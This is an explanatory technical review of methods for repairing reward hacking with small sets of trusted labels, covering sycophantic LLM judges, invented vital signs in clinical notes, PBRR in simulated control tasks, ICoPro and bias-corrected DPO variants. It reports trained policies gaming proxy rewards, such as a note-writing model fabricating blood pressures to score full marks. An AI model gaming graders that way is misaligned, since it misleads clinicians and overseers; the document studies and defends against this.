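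A control experiment shows that correct labels can also do harm. The researchers applied the same corrections to conversations in which the user denied the right answer. Training on the uncorrected judge gave an error of 3.4%, which envelope labels reduced to 2.4% and base-policy labels increased to 4.6%. Most of the base-policy labels set a right answer's score to 0 and left the wrong answer's score unchanged. The judge must have scored many of the right answers above 0, because the error rose when the labels replaced those scores and reduced the right answers' lead over the wrong ones. Developers who overwrite only some of the scores need to check that the trusted labels and the judge use the same scale.

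### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

The second experiment used transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote a clinical note for each, and the judge, Qwen3-8B, graded the note's completeness by giving 0 to 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs. This grading encouraged the policy to make things up. In one conversation, for example, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs were completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, and the judge gave it full marks.

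Other rubrics have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight in a collection of rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of omission criteria they met fell slightly.

In place of a physician, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra provided the gold reward, a quality score between 0 and 1, and counted the invented measurements. The correction then took four steps:

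1. Train Qwen3-4B on the uncorrected judge to obtain the judge-optimised policy.
2. Select eight notes from different conversations, using either the base policy or the envelope, and label them with the gold model.
3. Have GPT-5.6 Sol, a related model, rewrite the judge's rubric to fix the errors those notes revealed.
4. Train the original Qwen3-4B with DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs, on pairs of notes ranked by the corrected judge.

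The researchers ran the experiment three times and tested each policy on 16 new conversations. After 128 training updates, the results were:

| Measure | Untrained policy | Base-policy labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (gold reward) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness (original judge) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

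The difference in quality between the two corrections was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The size of the difference in fabrication is less certain, because about two thirds of the notes in the 19.8% came from one of the three runs. Envelope labels kept quality from falling, but the gain over the untrained policy is too small to count as an improvement. The experiment has no policy trained on the gold reward, so we can't calculate a recovery fraction.

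The published rubrics from one run suggest why the base-policy labels failed. Both rubrics include an instruction not to reward invented measurements, so eight ordinary notes from the base policy were enough to reveal the problem in this run. But the rubric based on those notes sets too small a penalty. It generally limits a section containing a false claim to 1 point and gives a section with no vital signs 0, so a policy can gain a point by inventing vital signs when the doctor mentions none. The rubric based on envelope notes removes this incentive by giving invented measurements 0 as well.

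An earlier version of the experiment, with older models and a single run, had similar results. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. The share was 17.4% after correction with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. With envelope labels, 65% of the notes still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training. Envelope labels corrected the error that training would have amplified, but most of the untrained model's other errors remained.

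### Labelling the judge-optimised policy directly

Because rejection sampling starts from the judge-optimised policy, developers could skip the rejection step and simply label that policy's outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe this as a single round of iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the standard practice of labelling the latest policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and training again. They compared the three sources of labels in both experiments, with 64 training updates for the clinical notes:

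| Measure | Base policy | Judge-optimised policy | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy error after 64 labels | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Sycophancy error after 256 labels | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Draws to collect all 116 answer labels | over 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |
| Clinical note quality | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 29 of 192 | 1 of 192 | 4 of 192 |
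| Unsupported claims per note | 6.72 | 3.56 | 4.62 |

On the clinical notes, the simpler method did at least as well as the envelope, and it produced fewer unsupported claims by a margin that chance would not easily explain. Most of the improvement over base-policy labels in this task therefore comes from looking at the judge-optimised policy, not from the envelope's reweighting.

The way the researchers set up the envelope also made the two methods similar. They adjusted S until rejection sampling would keep about 80% of the notes, and 17 of the 24 notes it selected were the same ones the simpler method chose. A whole note has a tiny probability p, because it is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. For such small values, the chance of keeping a note is approximately

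1 / (1 + p · e^(βS))

With S set this way, the sampler mostly discards the most probable fifth of the notes. Shorter notes tend to be more probable, so the selection may partly depend on length, as the conflict score does.

The envelope has a clear advantage when the proxy overrates different outputs by different amounts. In one simulation, the proxy gave four equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the judge-optimised policy produces the first about 400 times as often as the second, so its samples reveal little about the other three errors. Labels from this policy left the regret above 3.4, compared with 4.0 without correction, whereas 64 envelope labels reduced it to below 0.2. Another round of training would make the second error common and therefore easy to find, but each round requires more labels and another training run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*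 (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that most methods it tested gained little after three rounds.

The judge-optimised policy can also miss good outputs that the judge underrates, because training moves the policy away from them. The envelope gives these outputs more weight, so they are more likely to be labelled.

Developers can instead choose comparisons by the direction the policy is already moving. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) sometimes pairs an answer from a version of the policy pushed further from its starting point with one from a version pulled back towards it. This reduced the labelling and computation needed by over 40% when labelling alternated with training. A reward model provided all the labels and served as the true reward, so the experiment measured how efficiently the policy learned preferences and did not test whether the method could find a judge's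 systematic errors.

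## Repairing a hand-written reward in simulated control tasks

In a simulated control task, such as steering cars or dosing insulin, the proxy reward is usually a formula that a developer wrote by hand. It often scores most behaviour sensibly but overrates a few actions, and the trained policy then exploits them. Developers usually fix this by training a policy, watching what it does, editing the formula and training again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which automates this cycle. PBRR starts from the behaviour that training on the proxy produces, as labelling the judge-optimised policy's outputs does, but it compares this behaviour with a reference policy's.

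### A correction added to the proxy

PBRR keeps the developer's formula and adds a learned correction g to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(state, action, next state)

Some g turns any proxy into the true reward, so this form rules nothing out. The hope is that g is simpler than the whole reward and therefore takes fewer trusted labels to learn. In the experiments g is a neural network, and each round of repair has four steps:

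1. Train a policy on the repaired reward (in the first round, on the proxy alone).
2. Run this policy and the reference policy k times each. Each run gives a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions.
3. Collect a preference for each of the k² pairs that contain one trajectory from each policy.
4. Fit a new correction to all the preferences collected so far.

The reference policy might follow simple rules or be the policy previously in use. It doesn't have to be good, but it has to behave differently from the policy that exploits the proxy, because comparing trajectories that all exploit the same error can't expose that error. The annotators described earlier, who compared bad answers only with other bad answers, had the same problem.

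### One pair from the tomato gridworld

In the smallest test task, the agent has 100 steps to water nine tomatoes on a grid. One square holds a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy rewards the agent for being on that square. A policy trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters three of the tomatoes.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the true reward is 1 for each tomato watered, the proxy adds 1 for each step at the sprinkler, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Here is one pair of trajectories:

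| Trajectory | Behaviour | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the proxy-trained policy | Waters 1 tomato, then spends 90 steps at the sprinkler | 91 | 1 |
| B, from the reference policy | Waters 3 tomatoes | 3 | 3 |

A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward prefers B 88% of the time. Suppose the label is B. PBRR fits the correction by minimising a loss with three terms:

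loss = preference loss
+ λ₁ · average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the proxy ranks correctly
+ λ₂ · average of g(preferred trajectory)² over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

Here g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ.

The preference loss is the usual −log σ(preferred total − other total). Without correction, the loss for this pair is 88, because A's proxy total is 88 points higher than B's. Shifting the difference by 90 points in B's favour reduces the loss to 0.13. Raising B by 90 and lowering A by 90 have the same effect on the loss, so the preference alone doesn't determine which correction to use.

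The third term decides whether the correction raises B or lowers A, because raising B would add 90² · λ₂, or 8,100λ₂, while lowering A adds nothing. If the correction takes one point from each step at the sprinkler, the repaired reward equals the true reward, and the best policy waters all nine tomatoes. Raising B instead would have led the next policy to copy the reference policy's route and stop after watering three. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this when they trained with the preference loss alone.

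The second term limits changes to the proxy where it already matches the labeller's preferences. Suppose a later policy waters five tomatoes and the labeller prefers this to the reference policy's three. The proxy already ranks the two trajectories in the same order, but the preference loss would still fall if the correction widened the gap between their rewards. The second term discourages this by pulling the correction towards zero on both trajectories.

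Both weights equal 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy has ranked correctly. The penalties therefore shrink as such pairs accumulate, so the preferences have more influence if the proxy turns out to be wrong in some other way.

The loss has two weak points. First, it constrains only the total correction along a trajectory. The 90 points could come off the sprinkler, the tomato or the path between them, and other comparisons are needed to determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity causes some of the noise in their results. Second, a wrong label does extra damage. In the 12% of cases where the labeller prefers A, the proxy appears to have ranked the pair correctly, so the second term penalises the needed correction. In the gridworld, slightly noisier labels did not reduce performance, but doubling the noise setting did. Doubling it turns a label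 that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time.

### The four tasks

The other three tasks are simulators that earlier research on reward hacking had used, including Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What the proxy-trained policy does | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
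| Insulin dosing | Counts the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | Rewards standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters three of nine tomatoes | 361 |

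The researchers generated all the preferences from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels are noisy but unbiased. Labelling could also take less work than the preference counts suggest. The 6,241 preferences in a pandemic round come from comparing 79 trajectories from each of two policies, so an expert who could reliably score each trajectory would need to make only 158 judgements.

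Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods:

- training on the original proxy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and no new labels
- learning a reward from scratch, with preferences on the pairs about which an ensemble of reward models is most uncertain
- learning a reward from scratch from comparisons with the reference policy, with the same kind of penalty
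- residual reward modelling, which also adds a correction to the proxy but selects uncertain pairs and uses only the preference loss
- residual reward modelling with comparisons against the reference policy and the penalty.

They used the true reward to choose the best penalty for the methods that have one, which helps those methods. They also chose the reward networks' size and training settings using comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. Developers with a real task wouldn't have such trajectories.

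### How much performance the repair recovers

The results are scaled returns, with the reference policy at 0 and a policy trained on the true reward at 1. The recovery fraction instead puts 0 at the policy trained on the proxy reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic experiment, training on the proxy was so harmful that a policy no better than the reference policy would have had a recovery fraction of 98% but a scaled return of 0. The scaled return is therefore the stricter measure whenever the proxy-trained policy is worse than the reference policy.

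PBRR scored above 0 in all four tasks. After two updates, it beat every other method except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Those updates used 722 preferences in traffic and the gridworld, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. By the end of the labelling budget, PBRR matched or beat every other method in every task. The paper reports scaled returns only as plotted curves, so we can't give an exact recovery fraction for each task. The researchers described new policies trained on the repaired rewards as near-optimal in the three larger simulators.

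Learning from scratch was also unstable. In the gridworld, after about 1,800 preferences, the trajectory that visited more tomatoes had won many of the comparisons. The learned reward therefore counted every visit, including repeat visits, and the trained policy stayed on a single tomato. PBRR avoided this mistake because the proxy already rewarded only the first visit. Two published techniques for making preference learning more efficient did not remove PBRR's early lead, except in traffic, where one matched PBRR after the first batch of preferences.

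The original comparison used only three random seeds, which is few for methods whose performance can change sharply between updates. A later version of the paper adds six more and averages the middle five of the nine results. PBRR was then significantly better than every other method at one or more points in the run in three of the tasks, but not in traffic. This test is lenient because a method has several chances to pass it. Still, no other method was significantly better than PBRR at any point after labelling began. To save computation, the researchers ran the extra seeds for fewer rounds in every task except the gridworld.

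### Which parts of the method matter

Replacing the three-term loss with the preference loss alone made PBRR less stable and lowered its returns in all four tasks. Using the three-term loss in the residual methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in traffic. Both the loss and the comparisons with the reference policy therefore contribute to PBRR's performance.

The two penalties are less essential individually. In traffic and the gridworld, either one alone was enough. Dropping the penalty on correctly ranked pairs did the most harm in the pandemic task, and dropping the penalty on preferred trajectories did the most harm in insulin dosing.

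In another test, half of each batch compared two trajectories from the same trained policy. This slowed the early repair in the gridworld and the pandemic task and led to a later decline in the insulin-dosing task, as one would expect if contrast with the reference policy exposes the errors. In the pandemic task, however, the mixed batches eventually produced the better policy, perhaps because comparisons with a fixed reference reveal less once the trained policy is clearly better.

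Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example of this limit. After one correction, the trained policy picks a better option than the reference policy does. The proxy ranks these two options correctly, so the correction stops changing, even though a third option is better than both.

The reference policy does not have to be competent. Performance was largely unchanged when the reference was a randomly initialised network. The paper concludes that it matters more whether the reference policy visits usefully different situations than how well it performs. Being able to use a poor reference is a practical advantage over penalties for distance from a reference policy, which hold the trained policy close to whatever the reference does.

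### When the proxy is not too generous

The preference for lowering scores makes most sense if the proxy is *optimistic*, meaning it never gives a transition less than its true reward. Shang and colleagues' analysis supports this preference, since training makes overrated outputs more common. But a proxy can also underrate good behaviour, and lowering other scores corrects that only indirectly.

The insulin proxy penalises expensive treatment that keeps the patient healthy, and PBRR still beat the other methods there. In the gridworld, the researchers built a proxy that also punished the agent for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR came close to the optimum but needed more preferences. In traffic, they made the proxy by removing the reward for speed from the true reward, and one round of preferences was enough to repair it.

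Their pandemic test is less informative. Its proxy is the true reward with the penalty for critical cases made 20 times smaller. A smaller penalty can only raise a score, so this proxy still meets the paper's definition of optimism.

Repair needs a proxy that contains some information about the task. When the researchers replaced the gridworld formula with a random network, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

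### Longer training can undo the repair

A repaired reward is more useful if developers can train new policies on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with new random seeds and longer training runs. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training matched or improved performance. In the insulin dosing task, the policy was near-optimal at the original training length but deteriorated when training ran much longer.

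This probably happens because each round of repair only examines errors that a policy finds during that round's training. To save computation, the researchers had shortened these runs, using 150 iterations for insulin. A longer run optimises the reward harder and can reach errors that no comparison covered. The researchers advise developers to train the final policy for as long as the policies used during the repair. In a task like insulin dosing, extra training therefore requires extra labels too.

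### What the theory covers

The paper proves two kinds of result, and neither describes the main experiments.

The first is a bound on cumulative regret, the total true reward lost over T rounds by the policies chosen for comparison. The bound grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on average loss per round. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also needs a version of PBRR that checks whether comparing the trained policy with the reference would be informative enough. If not, the algorithm compares the two plausible policies it is most uncertain about. Finding those two policies is intractable in large tasks, so the main experiments omit this check.

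The latest version of the paper includes runs of the checked variant, but only on three random toy problems with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of those runs. The researchers had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty to a thousandth of its proven size for these runs, because with the full margin the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, and it is slightly looser than the bound for an existing method that learns from scratch. This means that starting from a bad proxy does little harm in the long run. The evidence that starting from a good proxy saves labels is experimental, except for a constructed example with n options. In that example, PBRR needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes n/2 on average.

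The second result concerns the version without the check. It guarantees that the repaired policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The argument has three steps:

1. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward makes no mistakes by that reward's standard, so the repaired reward ranks each of its trajectories at least level with every trajectory of the reference policy.
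2. The repaired reward reproduces every label, and the labels cover all such pairs. The true ranking must therefore be the same.
3. If every trajectory of the repaired policy is at least as good as every trajectory of the reference, its average is at least as good too.

The labels in this argument are noiseless and compare trajectories by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. The experiments instead sampled noisy labels based on total reward, because regret required too much computation. Regret and total reward can rank trajectories differently when outcomes depend on chance, since a good decision can have a bad outcome. The guarantee also requires that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy has stopped changing between rounds.

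The strongest assumption is that the comparisons include every trajectory that either policy could produce. Under this assumption, the proof implies more than the theorem claims. If the reference policy has any chance of acting perfectly from start to finish, the repaired policy must be optimal. Even a random policy has such a chance, so in theory it would be an ideal reference. In practice, a 100-step task with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, and the gridworld experiments sampled 19 trajectories from each policy per round.

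### Residual reward modelling

At about the same time, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) developed the same basic idea for robots in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also writing the true reward as a prior reward plus a learned residual. In the retitled version, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the network that learns the residual also receives the prior's score as an input, which makes some corrections very simple. If the prior has the wrong sign, for example, the network only has to add −2 times that score.

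Cao and colleagues report that their method improved performance with several kinds of prior, including a hand-written proxy, a reward inferred from demonstrations and even the negative of the proxy. On a real Franka Panda robot arm, the method succeeded in fewer steps than the baseline.

The method did much worse in the tomato gridworld. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the policy trained on the proxy heads straight for the sprinkler and sometimes waters tomatoes on the way. Comparisons between its trajectories show that watering more of these tomatoes is better, so the residual raises the reward along that route. This makes the next policy even less likely to go elsewhere, and it never finds the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. The researchers suspect that the method did well on the robot tasks because even the uncorrected prior led to real progress there.

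The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers, following Cao and colleagues' implementation, limited the residual to between −1 and 1 per step, so it can't fully cancel a larger error in the proxy. However, the method fails in the gridworld mainly because of which trajectories it compares.

*CoRe* (ICML 2026) uses preferences from vision-language models to add a residual to a hand-written reward. This costs less than human labelling, but the correction is only as trustworthy as those models.

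### Correcting actions instead of rewards

Both of these methods have a labeller judge which of two trajectories is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the labeller instead shows what the agent should have done. The paper's algorithm, ICoPro, assumes that the proxy and the labeller are both imperfect but tend to be wrong in different situations. It learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and its policy picks the action with the highest value. Training repeats three phases.

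In the *data collection* phase, the agent acts in the environment and the labeller reviews short segments of its behaviour. The labeller can pick a state in a segment and name a better action for that state.

In the *finetuning* phase, the algorithm adjusts the values to agree with these corrections. For each one it minimises

the highest value of Q(s, a) + margin(a), over all actions − Q(s, corrective action)

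The margin is 0 for the corrective action, which the labeller chooses, and 0.05 for all others, so the loss reaches zero only when the agent values the corrective action at least 0.05 above every other action. If a driving agent values speeding up at 0.50 and the corrective action, slowing down, at 0.30, the loss is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. This phase ends when the agent chooses the corrective action in 98% of the labelled states.

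In the *propagation* phase, the agent goes back to learning from the proxy reward, which also spreads the effect of the corrections to earlier states. The algorithm keeps the margin loss so that the proxy doesn't overwrite the corrections. It also applies this loss to unlabelled states, using the choices of a recent copy of the agent as substitute labels. These labels keep the policy stable but add no new trusted information.

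ICoPro leaves the reward function unchanged and stores its corrections only in the trained agent's values, so developers who want to train another agent on the same proxy need the labels again. PBRR instead produces a reward that they can reuse.

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on a highway driving simulator and ten Atari games, with labels on at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the games, the proxy kept only the sign of each score change. In *Hero*, for example, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature 50, but the proxy gave 1 for either. A previously trained agent acted as the labeller and corrected the action in each segment that it considered most costly. Average game scores for the seven harder games were:

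| Game | Proxy only | Corrections only | ICoPro, fewer labels | ICoPro, more labels | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,167 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 61 | 62 | 66 |
| Battlezone | 17,058 | 16,573 | 19,969 | 20,030 | 24,485 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,207 | 3,368 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,067 | 1,737 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,863 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
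| MsPacman | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,559 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

The "corrections only" column uses the larger number of labels, which was 8,000 in most games. With that many labels, ICoPro beat both single-source methods in every game. In Alien, however, plain imitation of all the labels collected during ICoPro's training matched ICoPro's score of 2,360.

These scores are weak evidence about repairing a biased reward, because Jiang and colleagues trained the labellers on the same proxy. The labellers had 4 to 10 million steps of practice in these games, while ICoPro had at most 2 million. The corrections therefore passed on the skill of a more experienced player, and the gap between the "proxy only" and "labeller" columns mostly reflects the labellers' extra practice.

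The highway simulator is a better test because the labeller was trained on a different reward from most of the agents it corrected. Four of the proxies rewarded speed and lane changes differently from the labeller's reward, and the simplest only penalised crashes. With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro roughly matched the labeller's crash rate, distance and speed under every proxy, while training on the proxy alone was unstable. A simpler method without finetuning or substitute labels did about as well here, so those two additions mattered mainly in the harder games. The results held when random actions replaced up to a quarter of the corrections, though random noise is easier to overcome than a consistent bias.

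Jiang and colleagues also ran a small study with 500 corrections from people. In the highway task, where the proxy only penalised crashes, ICoPro's average speed was 29.0 on a scale from 19 to 30, and it crashed in 22% of episodes. An agent that only imitated the same corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, ICoPro scored 7.8 and imitation alone scored −11.3. In both tasks, people had labelled too few states for imitation to work, and the proxy supplied much of the information the labels lacked.

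## Estimating the bias from a small trusted sample

Developers can also use trusted labels to estimate the proxy's average error. They have experts judge a small sample of outputs and measure how far the proxy's scores are, on average, from those judgements. They then subtract this difference from all the proxy's scores, including those for outputs that no expert has seen.

### Audit and subtract

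Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts audit 200 of them chosen at random. The judge passes 81% of the 200 and the experts pass 66%, so the judge's pass rate is too high by an estimated 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 65%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is right on average for any sample size, and gives its variance:

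variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − bias²)/n

Here p is the judge's pass rate on N answers, n is the number of audited answers, and d is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge's only errors are passing answers that should fail, d is 0.15 and the standard error is 2.6 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 3.3 points, and about 340 expert labels would be needed to match the corrected estimate.

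Including the judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge wrongly passes 25% of answers and wrongly fails 10%, its average bias is still 15 points, but the standard error rises to 4.1 points, higher than it would be without the judge. In this example, the correction stops helping once the judge disagrees with the experts on more than about 24% of answers. A refinement called PPI++ gives an unreliable judge less weight, so that with enough labels the result is never less precise than using the experts' labels alone. This guarantee fails with very few labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels.

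### When the audit is not random

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers cite sources the judge can't check. The judge's pass rate is 60 points too high on these and 10 points too high on the other 9,000, an average of 15 points across all the answers. If developers audit the 200 most suspicious answers, all 200 may come from the first group. The developers would then estimate the bias at 60 points and correct the judge's overall pass rate from 80% to 20%, when it should be 65%.

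Developers can still audit more of the suspicious answers if they know each answer's chance of selection. Say they pick 100 at random from each group. An answer from the first group had a 1 in 10 chance, so it stands for 10 answers, while one from the second group stands for 90. If the samples are typical, the judge wrongly passes 60 of the first hundred and 10 of the second:

(60 × 10 + 10 × 90) / 10,000 = 15%

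Without the weights, the estimate would be 70/200, or 35%. Weighting cannot correct the bias in an estimate from the audit of the 200 most suspicious answers, because the other answers had no chance of selection. Labels from conflict selection have the same problem, because its thresholds exclude many answers.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to get valid confidence intervals from such weighted audits, which in its experiments could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) explains that the most precise design selects each answer with probability proportional to the judge's expected root-mean-square error on it. For pass/fail verdicts, this error is the square root of the disagreement rate. Suspicious answers should then be about 2.4 times as likely to be audited as the others, which gives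 them 43 of the 200 labels. The even split above gives them 100 and is slightly less precise than a purely random audit.

### Correcting the training loss

Subtracting 15 points from every score improves the estimated pass rate but, like any constant shift, doesn't affect the trained policy. To change the policy, the correction has to differ between answers. For example, developers could subtract 60 points from answers with uncheckable citations and 10 from the rest. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to many groups of answers, including some that developers haven't named, provided that the data representation captures the judge's errors on them. Its experiments test the judge's predictions on preference benchmarks.

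Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead subtract the estimated error from the training loss. Their first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), builds on DPO, which uses the exponential formula to read an implied reward from the policy's own probabilities. For two answers, the implied difference in reward is

m = (1/β) · [log(π(y₁)/π_base(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_base(y₂))]

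The DPO loss is −log σ(m) if the label favours y₁ and −log σ(−m) if it favours y₂. DDPO minimises

average loss with AI labels
− average over audited pairs of w · (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The audited pairs have both labels. Where the labels agree, the correction is zero.

Suppose the AI judge prefers a confident answer to a hedged one 60% of the time and careful humans prefer it 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of hurried annotators. DPO on the AI labels settles at m = 0.41. When the two labels on a pair differ, their losses differ by m in size, so the correction adds 0.2m to the average loss. This moves the minimum to m = −0.41, the same as training on human labels.

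The weight w corrects for the human-labelled answers coming from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability that the model behind the AI-labelled data would write the two answers, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled data would. These ratios can become extreme for long texts. If the first model gives each token a 5% higher probability than the second, the ratio for a 200-token answer is about 17,000. The weight also doesn't account for how developers chose the pairs. Labels chosen because they looked suspect would need selection weights too, and Xia and colleagues leave active selection to future work.

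DDPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some available policy implies the true reward. Under these and some technical conditions, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

(β/ε) · (√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · error in w)

Here v measures how flexible the policy is, N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, and ν is how often the two kinds of label disagree. Cutting ν from 40% to 10% halves the second term, as does collecting four times as many human labels. But the bound is far too loose for language models, because ε has to be smaller than the base policy's probability of any answer, and a typical 100-token answer might have a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰.

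On a pair where the labels disagree, the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the human's choice more probable, so a network that can memorise individual pairs could reduce it without limit. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice developers need to stop training early.

### Why two errors multiply

The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It directly maximises the probability that a human would prefer the policy's answer to the base policy's, minus a KL penalty. Each training step works as follows:

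1. Sample answers from the current policy and the base policy, and have the AI judge compare them.
2. Estimate the judge's bias from the human-labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy and the base policy would be likely to produce.
3. Subtract this bias from the judge's average preference and update the policy.

Let e be the judge's error on a pair, w the correct weight and ŵ the weight that developers use. The judge's average is wrong by the average of w · e over the human-labelled pairs. The correction subtracts the average of ŵ · e, which leaves

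average of (w − ŵ) · e

The remaining error is therefore the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights. If the judge scores 15 points too high and the weights are 10% too low, the remaining error is 1.5 points. If either is exactly right, it is zero. This is why the bound on DIPO's shortfall contains this product, alongside terms that shrink with more data and a term for the KL penalty.

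DDPO's bound has a similar product but uses the square root of the disagreement rate. That rate stays high even for an unbiased judge. If humans and the judge each prefer an answer 60% of the time, their individual labels still differ on 48% of pairs.

DIPO still needs human-labelled pairs that resemble what the trained policy will produce. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO makes the best possible use of the labels, but only if the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow. A judge with a fixed bias doesn't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't apply, although the estimate is still right on average if the weights are exact.

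### How much DDPO and DIPO recovered

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference labels at random and then restored the true labels on a random 20% of all pairs. This left 32% of the labels wrong. They trained small models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters to continue film reviews positively, summarise forum posts and answer questions. Ordinary DPO on the same mixture was the baseline, and DPO on the true labels was the ceiling. The table gives win rates at different sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the output more random:

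| Task | Untrained | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, true labels | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 30.2% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% | 111% |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 49.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 102% |
| Dialogue with a weak AI judge, 0.1 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
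| Dialogue with a weak AI judge, 0.7 | 50.7% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 53% |

The first five rows use randomly reversed labels, so they provide little evidence about a systematically biased judge. The last two rows are more relevant. They use Qwen3-1.7B as the weak judge and the larger Qwen3-30B to supply the trusted labels and grade the results. The two models disagreed on 38% of pairs, close to the 40% of labels reversed in the main experiments, but DDPO recovered much less.

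DIPO recovered less than DDPO. The next table also includes DIPO+, which gives extra weight to the human labels, and Sampled IPO, a simpler method that learns from a fixed dataset without subtracting any bias.

| Task | IPO, mixed labels | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, true labels | DIPO recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.9% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 96.4% | 46% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 66.2% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 85.3% | 29% |
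| Summaries, 1.0 | 54.7% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% | 83.9% | 18% |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 0.7 | 57.4% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 12% |
| Summaries with a second AI judge, 0.1 | 77.6% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% | 21% |
| Summaries with a second AI judge, 1.0 | 65.5% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 82.7% | 13% |

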